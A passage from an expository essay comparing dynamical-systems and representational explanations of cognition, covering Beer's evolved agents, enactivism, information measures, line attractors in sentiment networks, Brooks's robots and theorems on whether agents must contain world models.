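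The two sides may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bechtel suspects that dynamicists often oppose representations because any in their own systems would have a very different format from the sentence-like ones found elsewhere in cognitive science. He also suggests that they may be rejecting only higher-level representations, such as concepts, while he is defending low-level ones. He quotes van Gelder and Robert Port as allowing that the states, attractors and trajectories of a dynamical system can represent things, as long as the system's law doesn't operate on them as symbols. Bechtel at least partly persuaded one blogger who had long favoured van Gelder's argument, according to *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015).

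The governor may also be a poor guide to more complicated systems. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks enactivists rely too heavily on intuitions about it, and proposes analog computers as a better comparison. His example is the MONIAC, a machine that modelled a national economy with coloured water. The water in its tanks obeyed continuous laws, as the governor's arms do, but its levels also stood for sums of money.

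### An agent that catches circles

Beer wanted an example closer to cognition than a governor but still simple enough to analyse completely. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he studied a simulated creature that moves left and right along the ground while objects fall towards it one at a time. It must catch circles and avoid diamonds.

The agent's body is a circle 30 units wide. Its eye consists of seven rays that fan out upwards over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which are all connected to one another and drive two motor neurons. The agent's horizontal velocity depends on the difference between the motor neurons' outputs. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other.

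Each neuron has a state s that changes according to

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The sum is the weighted input from other neurons, where w is the strength of a connection, g and θ are constants, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last term, I, is the input from a ray, which only sensory neurons receive. The time constant τ determines how slowly a neuron responds. If a neuron starts at 0 and receives a steady total input of 4, its state approaches 4. After two units of time, it reaches about 2.5 if the time constant is 2, but only about 0.7 if the time constant is 10. The network's earlier state therefore affects what happens next, whereas the image networks described earlier compute their activations afresh for every picture.

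Beer set the weights and other constants with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that perform better. He scored each agent on how close it ended up to circles and how far from diamonds. Seven of his 14 runs produced an agent that scored above 90%, and he analysed the best one. It scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. As with a trained network, nobody had designed its internal workings, so Beer had to find out how it did the task.

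The agent first centres the object in its field of view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get narrower until the agent stops underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent starts in much the same way, but at the second change of direction it pauses and then moves off. Seven rays give such a coarse view that the two shapes would look nearly the same in a single early snapshot, and the sweeping probably exaggerates the small differences between them.

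The agent distinguished circles from diamonds by their width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42.4. When Beer added the corners of a diamond to a circle one at a time, a single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, but the corner pointing towards the agent made little difference. In tests with objects of many shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33, although it also caught many objects about 40 units wide.

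The whole system has 16 variables, 14 for the states of the neurons and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. It has no attractors, since the object never stops falling. To analyse it, Beer separated the agent from the environment. He held an object still at one position, which fixed the sensory input, and calculated the attractor that the network would settle into. That attractor gave the velocity at which the agent would eventually move. He repeated this for every position to map the regions where the agent would move towards the object, the regions where it would move away, and a central region where it would stay still.

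In a real trial the object moves on before the network can settle. The network's state always lags behind the changing attractor, and this lag carries the agent past the object and produces the sweeps. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, performance dropped sharply. With a circle, the agent overshoots and turns back several times, then enters the central region slowly enough to stop. A diamond is wider, so it crosses more rays at a given height. This makes the regions where the agent moves away larger and makes them begin higher up, so the agent usually moves aside before it can come to rest.

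This also explains why the agent catches objects about 40 units wide. Its path crosses the midline several times, and as an object gets wider, the central region moves up to meet earlier crossings. The agent catches circles at the fourth crossing and objects about 40 units wide at the third. If that is right, there should be two more ranges of width at which it catches objects, one for the second crossing and one for the first. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both ranges, one from about 48 to 54 units and the other starting at about 59. The agent had never encountered objects this wide during its evolution, so this was a real test of the explanation.

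Beer traced the agent's stopping to particular neurons. Interneuron 9 drives one of the sweeps, and on the last sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts it off. He predicted that cutting the connection between them at that moment would make the agent miss. When he cut it, the agent went past the circle and then avoided it.

Beer says explicitly that describing the coupled behaviour is not enough, and that explaining it means taking the system apart and studying how the pieces interact. This supports Bechtel's point about the governor, where the engine, the arms and the valve each work on different physical principles. An explanation can break a system into parts even if the parts continuously affect one another.

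### Where the decision is

To find out when the agent decides that an object is a circle, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or a diamond for a circle, at different times during the fall. The outcome flipped back and forth as he varied the time of the swap. If the agent had decided at a single moment, only swaps before that moment would have changed what it did. With circles, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object, largely committed during the first sweep, uncommitted again during later sweeps, and committed at each change of direction, and its commitment became stable only near the end.

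This is because a swap replaces one map of attractors with another, and what the agent does next depends on where the object is and what state the network is in. The occasional mistakes have the same cause. A circle that the agent wrongly avoids enters the same central region as one it catches, but the network is in a different state at the time, so the agent moves off before it can settle.

Even the agent's preference for circles depends on how far away the object is. When Beer held an object still 75 units above the agent, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse. The reversal never affects an ordinary trial, because by the time an object is that low the agent is already underneath it or well out of the way. Beer concludes that the distinction between circles and diamonds exists only in the interaction between the agent's network, its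 body and a falling object.

He also found nothing in the network that he was willing to call a representation. No neuron detected circles or corners, and he saw no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood for width. The interneurons were active at several points during both kinds of trial, and their activity mattered because of how it changed the agent's movement and its sensitivity to later inputs. He doesn't think that cutting the connection to interneuron 9 showed otherwise, because he holds that if disturbing a part causes a specific failure, this is at best evidence that the part has a dynamical role.

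That seems right about the cut connection but less convincing as a general rule. Cutting a connection breaks something, whereas when researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to change a disc, the network went on playing legal moves for a different board, which the researchers had predicted from their interpretation of the activations. Beer didn't attempt such an edit or train a probe. The interneurons must carry some information about width, though, because width can affect the agent's movement only through them. Other researchers have since measured such information in similar agents.

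In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents for the same task and found a less scattered decision. His agents also relied on width. In the one he analysed, the activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, so a probe would have decoded width from almost any of them but revealed very little. When he briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times, only two of the five made any difference, and only during a short period. A perturbation in that period made the agent treat a diamond as a circle. Swapping the shapes changed the agent's course only if it was done early in the fall.

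Two agents with the same body, the same kind of network and the same task can therefore differ in how spread out their decisions are. Beer acknowledges that he had not yet checked whether his results would generalise to other agents. He did establish that a decision can be spread over an agent and an object, and in that case someone looking for the moment of choice only inside the network would not find it.

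### Autonomy and sense-making

This analysis does not involve life, value or meaning. The coupled equations apply equally well to a governor, a simulated agent and a bacterium. Enactivists, especially those in the autopoietic tradition, think the bacterium differs from the other two in a way that matters for cognition, and they use three concepts to explain how.

A bacterium is autonomous in the sense introduced earlier, because its processes produce and maintain one another. It is also precarious, because each process would run down without the others. Its membrane falls apart if nothing repairs it, whereas the arms of a governor drop when the engine stops but stay intact.

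Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for a precarious system's regulation of its own interaction with the environment according to what is good or bad for it. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar. The sugar is food because the bacterium can metabolise it, not because of its molecular structure alone.

Beer's constraint on trajectories illustrates what this adds. For the bacterium, the constraint is roughly that it must not run out of energy, which follows from how the bacterium is organised. If the trajectory violates this constraint, there is soon no agent left for the law A to describe. For the circle-catching agent, Beer chose the constraint himself, and the agent could miss every circle without any damage to its network.

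This is why many enactivists don't consider a body and a sensorimotor loop enough. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) sets two requirements for an artificial agent, neither of which Beer's agent meets. An agent should be autonomous, meaning it generates and maintains its own identity as a system, and adaptive, meaning it regulates its interactions to avoid conditions in which it would break down.

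Beer's account of how the agent catches circles is complete without these concepts, and it predicted two results that nobody had seen. Autonomy is supposed to explain why anything matters to an agent, and it has much less mathematics behind it. Weinstein, who is sympathetic, writes that people have so far used dynamical concepts only heuristically to discuss ideas such as affordances and autonomy, and that a rigorous theory is lacking. A reader can accept explanations by coupling without deciding whether only living things have minds.

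### Absent things and known mistakes

A circle is in front of Beer's agent throughout the trial, but people also plan journeys, remember the dead and wonder whether a contract is fair. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems like these "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent or imaginary, or things that share no obvious physical feature. An agent facing such a problem has nothing to be coupled to, so it seems to need an internal stand-in for what is missing.

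Beer argues that such behaviour requires only internal state. A system whose state changes more slowly than its surroundings can respond to things that have gone, carry out a sequence of actions without prompting, and prepare for future events. The law dx/dt = x − x³ + p is enough for a simple case. Suppose a ball raises p to 0.5 while it is in view, then disappears behind a wall on the right. After it has gone, p returns to 0 but x stays at 1. If a positive x makes the agent go right when the wall comes down, the agent will look in the correct place. Two attractors and a bifurcation explain this completely. Beer adds that every physical system has internal states, and hardly anyone would call them all representations.

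An agent can sometimes store information outside its brain. Weinstein describes a "tetrapus", an octopus with four tentacles, each as thick in the middle as its beak, the only hard part of its body. If a tentacle goes far enough through a hole to bend on the other side, the animal can fit through. It can leave the tentacle there while it feeds, and pull itself through when it smells a predator. The tentacle's position takes the place of a memory of the escape route and a belief that the hole is big enough.

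Beer is right that having internal states isn't the same as having representations, but the ball example suggests that he may have conceded more than he intended. The value of x carries information about where the ball went, guides the agent when the ball is absent, and would be wrong if someone moved the ball to the left without the agent noticing. It is therefore a stand-in in the sense that the predictive account of the outfielder required. The dynamical explanation of how the state persists is compatible with the claim that the state stands for the ball's location, and Beer accepts the word "representation" wherever researchers can reliably identify inner configurations that make sense as stand-ins.

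Abstract categories are harder for the dynamicist to explain. Fair contracts have no common width or colour, so a system that responds to all of them alike has to convert very different inputs into a similar state. Beer points out that different stimuli can put a dynamical system into the same internal state, so this is possible. But most people would say that a state produced by very different fair contracts, and not by unfair ones, represents fairness. The dynamicist's best reply is probably that the sorting depends on continuing interaction, such as reading, asking and arguing, rather than on any single state. That may be true in some cases, but nobody has analysed one in nearly as much detail as the circles and diamonds.

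In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark raises a different problem. He imagines a child playing the circles and diamonds task as a video game. She may make a move and know at once that it is a mistake, but be unable to stop herself. An adult may read a sign on a broken toilet that says not to flush, understand it, and flush anyway. In both cases the person acts against what they know. Beer's agent has no such gap between knowledge and action, because the same few neurons do whatever judging it does and also move its body, so its movements are the only evidence of its judgements.

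Clark doubts the test with swapped shapes because of the same gap. Beer counted a decision as made only once it was irreversible, but people often decide firmly and then change their minds, sometimes for no new reason. It would be odd to say they hadn't decided the first time. Clark's cases also allow for misrepresentation that is distinct from failure at the task. The child who moves the wrong way has represented the object correctly. Someone else might mistake a diamond for a circle, slip, and avoid it by accident.

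Clark accepts that cognition could be spread over brain, body and world, and he doesn't claim that the brain is special. People also keep track of things on their fingers or with pen and paper. He worries that describing everything in one mathematical language hides the difference between forces that merely affect what an agent does and forces that affect it by changing what the agent thinks. He admits that he may seem to be unfairly changing his demand, since he had earlier asked for behaviour directed at absent things.

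A dynamicist could meet part of this demand by building an agent with two interacting subsystems, one that moves and one that reports. Coupled equations would describe both and might predict when they would disagree. Beer and his colleagues had already begun to evolve agents for tasks that involve short-term memory and selective attention. But you would want to call the child's report correct and the movement a mistake, and the equations alone don't supply the idea of a correct report, because that requires saying what the report was about.

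Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, thinks that a full account of cognition will need both kinds of concept, and that the important question is how information-processing structures can arise in a dynamical system. Mitchell's view fits the evidence better than that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed building intelligent machines without inner models. In the abstract of a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer takes it as settled that the proper object of study is the whole system of brain, body and environment, but still asks when an internal state of that system should count as a representation.

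## One network analysed in both ways

A researcher can apply both kinds of explanation to the same system. In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams analysed a new simulated agent once with information theory and once with dynamical systems theory. In a talk about this work, Beer describes the two theories as lenses for examining any system. He would rather ask what each one reveals, and how the results connect, than which approach to cognition is right.

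### Catching the smaller object

Two objects fall towards the agent, one after the other. The agent has to catch the second object if it is smaller than the first, and avoid it otherwise. The second object's size alone doesn't determine the right response. If the second object is 25 units wide, the agent should catch it if the first was 30 units wide and avoid it if the first was 20. Information about the first object's size therefore has to persist after that object has gone, which makes this a small representation-hungry problem, unlike catching circles.

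The agent that Beer and Williams analysed was also evolved with a genetic algorithm. It watched the first object passively and moved only when the second one fell.

For the informational analysis, they ran trials with many object sizes and measured, at each moment, the mutual information between each neuron's activity and the size of the first object. This let them follow the information through the network and see which neurons still carried it after the object had gone. While the second object fell, they also measured how much information each neuron's activity carried about the relative size of the two objects, which the agent needs for its task.

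For the dynamical analysis, they froze the sensory input and looked for attractors, as Beer had done with the circle-catching agent. Early in the second object's fall, the network has only one attractor and heads towards it in every trial. As the object gets closer, a bifurcation produces two attractors, and the trajectories separate into two bundles. The agent catches the object in one bundle and avoids it in the other.

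The two analyses are connected because a neuron's information about size depends on how far apart the trajectories for different sizes are. Suppose the first object comes in four equally common sizes, which leave a neuron in states 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reading the state to the nearest tenth reveals the size, so the neuron carries 2 bits. If the state then decays towards zero with a time constant of 2, after ten units of time all four values lie between 0.006 and 0.03, so the reading is zero for every size and the information is gone. With a time constant of 50, the values are about 0.8, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.3, and the neuron still carries 2 bits. An attractor that draws trajectories together therefore destroys information, while a bifurcation that drives them apart makes a distinction easier to read. In Beer and Williams's agent, one neuron's information about relative size peaked while the catching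 and avoiding bundles were furthest apart.

Mutual information is a property of a whole set of trials, whereas a trajectory describes a single trial, so the informational description is not simply the dynamical one with some detail left out. If a researcher tested the agent with first objects of only one size, every neuron would carry zero bits about that size, even though the network's equations were unchanged. A researcher can also use the equations, but not the bit counts, to predict the effect of disturbing a neuron.

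Both analyses separate the agent from its environment. A modeller could write a single law for the two together, but freezing the sensory input treats the network as a separate system with inputs. An enactivist therefore can't object to the informational analysis just because it separates the two.

A dynamical analysis can even produce a description that looks like a computer program. In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer studied agents that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them shut for inedible food. A smell indicated which kind was coming, but the meaning of the smells reversed without warning. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When the researchers plotted one network's state at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment, the points fell into separate clusters. They treated each cluster as one state and drew up a finite state machine, which is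 a list of states with rules for moving between them. The machine follows one cycle while the first smell means edible food and another while the second does. The researchers warned that the machine only summarises the network's normal operation. For example, it has no rule for a smell that never stops, but the network's equations cover that case.

### Where the size is kept

Beer reports that evolution produced both strongly embodied and largely disembodied strategies for comparing the two objects. A disembodied agent keeps information about the first object's size in its neurons. An embodied agent might, for instance, move further to the side after a large object than after a small one, and then react differently to the second object because of its own position.

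An experimenter could tell these two agents apart by moving each one to a new position after the first object and before the second. The disembodied agent should still make the right choice if it can get back in time, but the embodied agent should behave as if the first object had been a different size. Informational analysis can detect both strategies, because a researcher can measure the mutual information between size and position as easily as between size and a neuron's activity. A researcher who measured only the neurons might find the memory in the disembodied agent and conclude that the embodied agent had none.

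Whether the embodied agent has a representation depends on the definition. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) proposes a definition under which the agent would not have one. Information counts as representational only if it is about relevant features of the environment, is in the agent's internal states, and goes beyond what the sensors currently supply. Under this definition, a digital camera represents nothing, because the light on its chip completely determines its internal state.

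Their measure, R, is the information that the internal states M share with the environment E, given the state of the sensors S:

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains after seeing only the sensors, and H(E|S,M) is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the internal states. Suppose the first object was large or small with equal probability, so the initial uncertainty about its size is 1 bit.

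| How the agent keeps the bit | H(E\|S) | H(E\|S,M) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object has gone, and a neuron remembers its size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The object is still visible, and a neuron relays the sensor reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent has moved left or right according to the size, and senses its own position | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case the agent has a good memory, but its sensors can read the remembered information from the world, so the neurons add nothing. Marstaller and colleagues want this result because they are trying to separate representation from reaction to what is present. It also means that a low R is not evidence that an agent can't use information about the past.

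The measure can find information that an ordinary probe would miss. Let E be whether a lamp has changed since a moment ago, S whether it is on now, and M a neuron that records whether it was on before. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off at each moment, neither M nor S alone gives any information about E, so a probe trained only on the neuron would do no better than chance. Together, M and S determine E, so R is 1.

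### Does evolution favour representation?

Marstaller and colleagues used R to test whether representation helps an agent succeed. They adapted Beer's circle-catching task so that blocks two or four units wide fall diagonally, and the agent must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has four sensors, with a blind spot in the middle, that register only whether something is overhead. Only three of the eight patterns the sensors can produce are enough to determine the block's size, and no single pattern is enough to determine which way the block is drifting. The agent therefore has to compare readings from at least two moments.

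They evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes. One was an artificial neural network, and the other, called a Markov brain, consisted of on-off nodes connected by logic gates. They did 200 runs of each kind, with 10,000 generations per run, and tested the controllers on all 80 possible starting conditions. The Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 runs, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80.

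On average, R rose over the generations in both kinds of network, and rose further in the Markov brains. Individual nodes often carried partial information about several things, such as the block's size and direction. The internal states were also more closely related to the world two updates earlier than to the present world, as you would expect of a memory. In the Markov brains, the motors became harder to predict from the latest sensor readings, which suggests that the internal states were increasingly guiding the movement. This is relevant to whether the agents used the information, which R doesn't measure.

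The neural network results don't fully support the overall conclusion that R increases with fitness whatever the system. At the end of evolution, fitter Markov brains tended to have higher R (rank correlation 0.55), but the neural networks showed no such relation (−0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Marstaller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which neural networks with fixed wiring became fitter while R stayed about the same.

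Some of this may be due to the measurement. To calculate R, they reduced each hidden unit's continuous value to 0 or 1. Their argument that this can't bias the result strictly holds only when the divisions are very fine. Discarding detail about the internal states can only lower R, so the neural networks may have held more information than they measured. They also chose in advance the four facts that E describes, such as the block's size and direction, and a network might have stored information about something else.

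### Two agents with one neuron each

Beer and Williams's dynamical analysis first treated the network's input as fixed, then let it change. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) constructed an example in which a network's behaviour in isolation is a very poor guide to its behaviour when coupled to something else.

Their model has two identical agents that move around an empty plane. Each has a circular body, two motors and two sound sensors, and makes a constant sound. A genetic algorithm rewarded them for getting close to each other. The agents began with three neurons each. Froese and colleagues removed one neuron and then another, evolving the agents a little further each time, and found that one neuron each was enough. The agents spiral towards each other and then keep colliding.

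A single neuron of this kind can't oscillate when its input is constant. Its rate of change depends only on its current state, so if it is rising as it passes a given value, it can never fall back through that value. It has to settle at a fixed point, as it did when the researchers isolated it. Chaos requires at least three dimensions in a smooth continuous system.

When the agents interacted, however, each neuron's activity oscillated without ever exactly repeating. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two almost identical states move apart, was 0.091. At that rate a tiny difference grows to about two and a half times its size in ten units of time, which makes the activity mildly chaotic. For the isolated neuron the exponent was −0.414, so a difference shrinks to less than 2% of its size in the same period. When the researchers let the agents pass through each other instead of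 colliding, the agents came to rest in the same place and the oscillation stopped.

Froese and colleagues were responding to philosophers who accept that the environment affects cognition but deny that this makes it part of cognition. They argue that a process belongs to a system if it both depends on and supports other processes in that system. An outside signal that drives a neuron fails this test because the neuron doesn't affect the signal, but the partner passes because each agent's movements change what the other hears. They conclude that the interaction is part of the neuron's complex activity and not just a cause of it.

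A critic can reply that the neuron obeys the same equation in both conditions. If you recorded everything its sensors received during an encounter and played the recording to an isolated copy in the same starting state, the copy would produce the same chaotic activity. This seems right, but the two would differ as soon as someone intervened. Pushing the original neuron changes how the agent moves and therefore what it hears next, whereas pushing the copy would not change the recording. Most interventions on trained networks are like pushing the copy, because the researcher edits activations while the network processes a fixed input. That is harmless for a network that labels photographs, but it could mislead someone studying a network that steers a robot.

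Froese and colleagues claim only that nothing in principle prevents human minds from extending into their surroundings. Their model does not establish that this happens. They point out that it is extremely simple, that they didn't search systematically for other solutions, and that the same results would apply to interacting single cells.

### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

Researchers also apply dynamical methods to networks trained for practical tasks. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a list of activations h, called its hidden state. At each word x, it updates the hidden state by the same rule, replacing h with F(h, x). This makes the network a dynamical system that changes in discrete steps.

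In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to study such a network by finding its fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. A computer holds the input x constant and searches for values of h that minimize the squared distance between F(h, x) and h. A value of h is a fixed point if this distance is zero, and a slow point, from which the state barely drifts, if the distance is very small.

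Near such a point, the researcher can replace F with a linear approximation. Each step then multiplies a small displacement from the point by a table of derivatives. In certain directions, this only scales the displacement by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the displacement halves with each word, and about a thousandth of it is left after ten words. If it is 0.99, about 60% is left after fifty. A line attractor is a row of fixed points with an eigenvalue near 1 along the row and smaller ones across it. After a disturbance, the state quickly returns to the line but stays at its new position along it.

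Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found approximate line attractors in networks trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, which could in principle have learned complicated computations in many dimensions. Favourable and unfavourable words push the network's state in opposite directions along the line, and neutral words leave it roughly where it was. The state's final position on the line gives the answer.

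A running total can't deal with "not good", because it counts "good" as favourable. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this problem in a toy task where "not" reverses the words that follow for four steps and "extremely" strengthens only the next word. The trained network still had a line of slow points, each with a single eigenvalue close to 1. It also had directions in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" died away. Roughly, a modifier moves the state to where the next words have a different effect, and the state then returns to normal.

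According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts texts into N categories typically has attractors that form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex has one dimension fewer than the number of categories because only the differences in evidence between categories matter. Adding the same amount of evidence for every category wouldn't change the answer.

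This is the kind of dynamical explanation that van Gelder recommended. But it is a post-hoc analysis of a trained network's internals, and the network is not coupled to the text, which stays the same whatever the network does. Maheswaranathan and colleagues themselves describe what the networks learned as low-dimensional representations.

Suppose that "superb" is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "dull" is three times as common in negative ones. An ideal observer who starts with even odds and treats words as independent evidence would add ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds for "superb" and subtract ln 3, or 1.10, for "dull". The total is 0.29, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% probability that the review is positive. A network that moves 1.39 units one way along a line and 1.10 units back has done the same sum. Its position is both a point on an attractor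 and a belief state, like those that Shai and colleagues found in transformers. This example does not show whether a real sentiment network's positions match the ideal probabilities.

The line also does well on Harding's criteria. It carries information about sentiment, the output layer uses that information, and a sarcastic review could push the state to the wrong end. A researcher could test this interpretation further by moving the state along the line halfway through a review and checking whether the final judgement shifts by the expected amount.

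Fixed-point analysis doesn't transfer easily to transformers. It describes what happens when the same rule repeatedly updates a list of numbers, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. A transformer also keeps its activations for earlier words and can use them directly, so it doesn't have to carry everything it needs in one running state. When it generates text, its outputs become part of its later inputs, but the stored record grows with every word, so it isn't obvious what would count as returning to the same state.

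### Rivals or translations

Van Gelder presented dynamics as an alternative to representation, but the mathematics is compatible with both. Beer himself denies that the dynamical approaches in cognitive science amount to a single hypothesis. One researcher can find a line attractor in a network's activations, and another can decode the evidence for a positive review from the same activations, without contradicting each other. The first learns how the state persists and what would disturb it, while the second learns what it is useful for. Each can partly restate the other's result in their own terms, but would lose some information by relying only on that restatement.

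The accounts can still conflict over particular systems, and sometimes a system's dynamics show which is right. In *Dynamics Underneath Symbols*, Nakajima (2014) evolved agents to walk up a T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a token they passed on the way, then compared the best agent from generation 100 with the best from generation 1,500. The early agent's response depended on the state of its internal rhythm when it reached the token. A "left" token made it turn left if the token was in one stretch of the corridor, but right if it was in most other places. The late agent turned the correct way wherever the token was.

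Nakajima concludes that the early agent has no static representation of what the token means, but that it might be reasonable to say the late one does. The same equations describe both agents. "It takes the token to mean left" is a short explanation that covers all thirty positions for the late agent, but for the early agent it predicts the wrong turn more often than the right one. So a representational description can be useful for one network and not for another with the same design, and a researcher has to look at the dynamics to find out.

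In *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, Mendes Gonçalves (2025) offers a more general way to reconcile the two accounts. He argues that autopoietic enactivism is compatible with representations inside an organism, as long as their content is a practical tool for scientific modelling and not a property of the states themselves. He thinks this position, which is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss, dissolves the hard problem of content. An enactivist could then say that a position on the line attractor stands for evidence, without implying that the network makes sense of anything. But representationalists would concede more than enactivists, since many of them think a state's content helps explain why the system succeeds.

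Beer and Williams's task raises the question of where a system keeps the information it needs, and that question doesn't depend on a theory of content. Evolved agents could store an object's size either in the network or in their position. If something moved an agent to a random place between the two objects, its position would no longer be a reliable record, and agents that stored the size in the network would have the advantage.

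## Whether capable agents must contain a model of their world

Rodney Brooks built a series of robots on the principle that a capable machine does not need an internal model of the world. An engineer might conclude that it does need one, which it updates as things change, because records kept in the surroundings are easily disturbed.

### Robots that consult the world

Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

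Brooks built his control systems in layers, a design he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer generally connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. A traditional robot instead has separate modules for perception, reasoning and movement, none of which produces any behaviour alone. Brooks's layers consist of very simple machines that send each other short messages. A higher layer takes control by blocking a lower layer's message or replacing it with its own. Each block or replacement lasts two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds in most of his robots, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control.

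Rodney Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The first treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, four times as strong at half the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the total push. The second made the robot wander by adding a random heading about every ten seconds. The third picked out distant places and steered towards them. Because the first layer could turn the robot aside at any moment, the third measured how far the robot had travelled and corrected the heading.

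Another robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and collected empty soda cans from their desks. The modules that produced its behaviour did not communicate with each other. One module found a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's module monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would take it and retract its arm as usual, because it had no model of where cans come from.

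Brooks did not rule out maps. Toto, a later robot, explored a building and assigned a small group of machines to each landmark it recognised, such as a wall or a corridor. Links connected the groups for neighbouring landmarks, and the group for the robot's present location became the most active. When someone chose a destination, activity spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot from place to place. Brooks says Toto has a map, although the robot has no central store and no part that plans the whole route. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected the traditional kind of representation, a complete and objective model of the world, but allowed partial ones.

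### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years before Brooks's essay, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. This theorem seemed to make Brooks's project impossible. As a corollary, they concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate efficiently for survival.

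The proof establishes less than this suggests. Suppose the weather would leave a room 5, 10 or 15 degrees too cold, and a heater can add 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A regulator succeeds if the final temperature varies as little as possible, so the best one adds exactly what is missing. Conant and Ashby proved, roughly, that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same condition in the same way. They call this regulator a model because it pairs each state of the weather with a setting of the heater.

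The standard complaint is that this sense of "model" is very weak. If the walls were so thick that the weather made no difference, the best rule would be to leave the heater on one setting forever, and that rule would also count as a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one. Thobani notes that cognitive scientists have nevertheless cited it as such evidence. John Wentworth tried to repair the result in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes his view that the claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables and structure from information about them.

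### A model recovered from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about a much more demanding kind of model. It defines a world model as an estimate of every transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone with all these estimates could simulate the environment, which the rule for the heater would not help them do.

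They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent must have at least two actions to choose from. It can be any system that always picks the same action given the same goal and history, however it was built or trained.

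A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. Regret (δ) measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies to an agent whose regret is at most δ, for some δ less than 1, on every goal up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

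Suppose a robot has learned to get around a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can recover it from the robot's choices. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

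The buttons do nothing except reveal which option the robot has chosen. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to choose whichever option is more likely to succeed. The researcher repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
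| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

The robot switches to blue at k = 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 7/10, or 0.7. This matches the true probability partly by luck, since a door that opened 72% of the time would give the same estimate. A robot with a regret of 0.1 has to make the same choices, because the worse option is never close enough to the better one to be allowed. With a regret of 0.5, it could press blue at k = 6 or red at k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.6 or 0.8.

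If p is the true probability, the error is never more than

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

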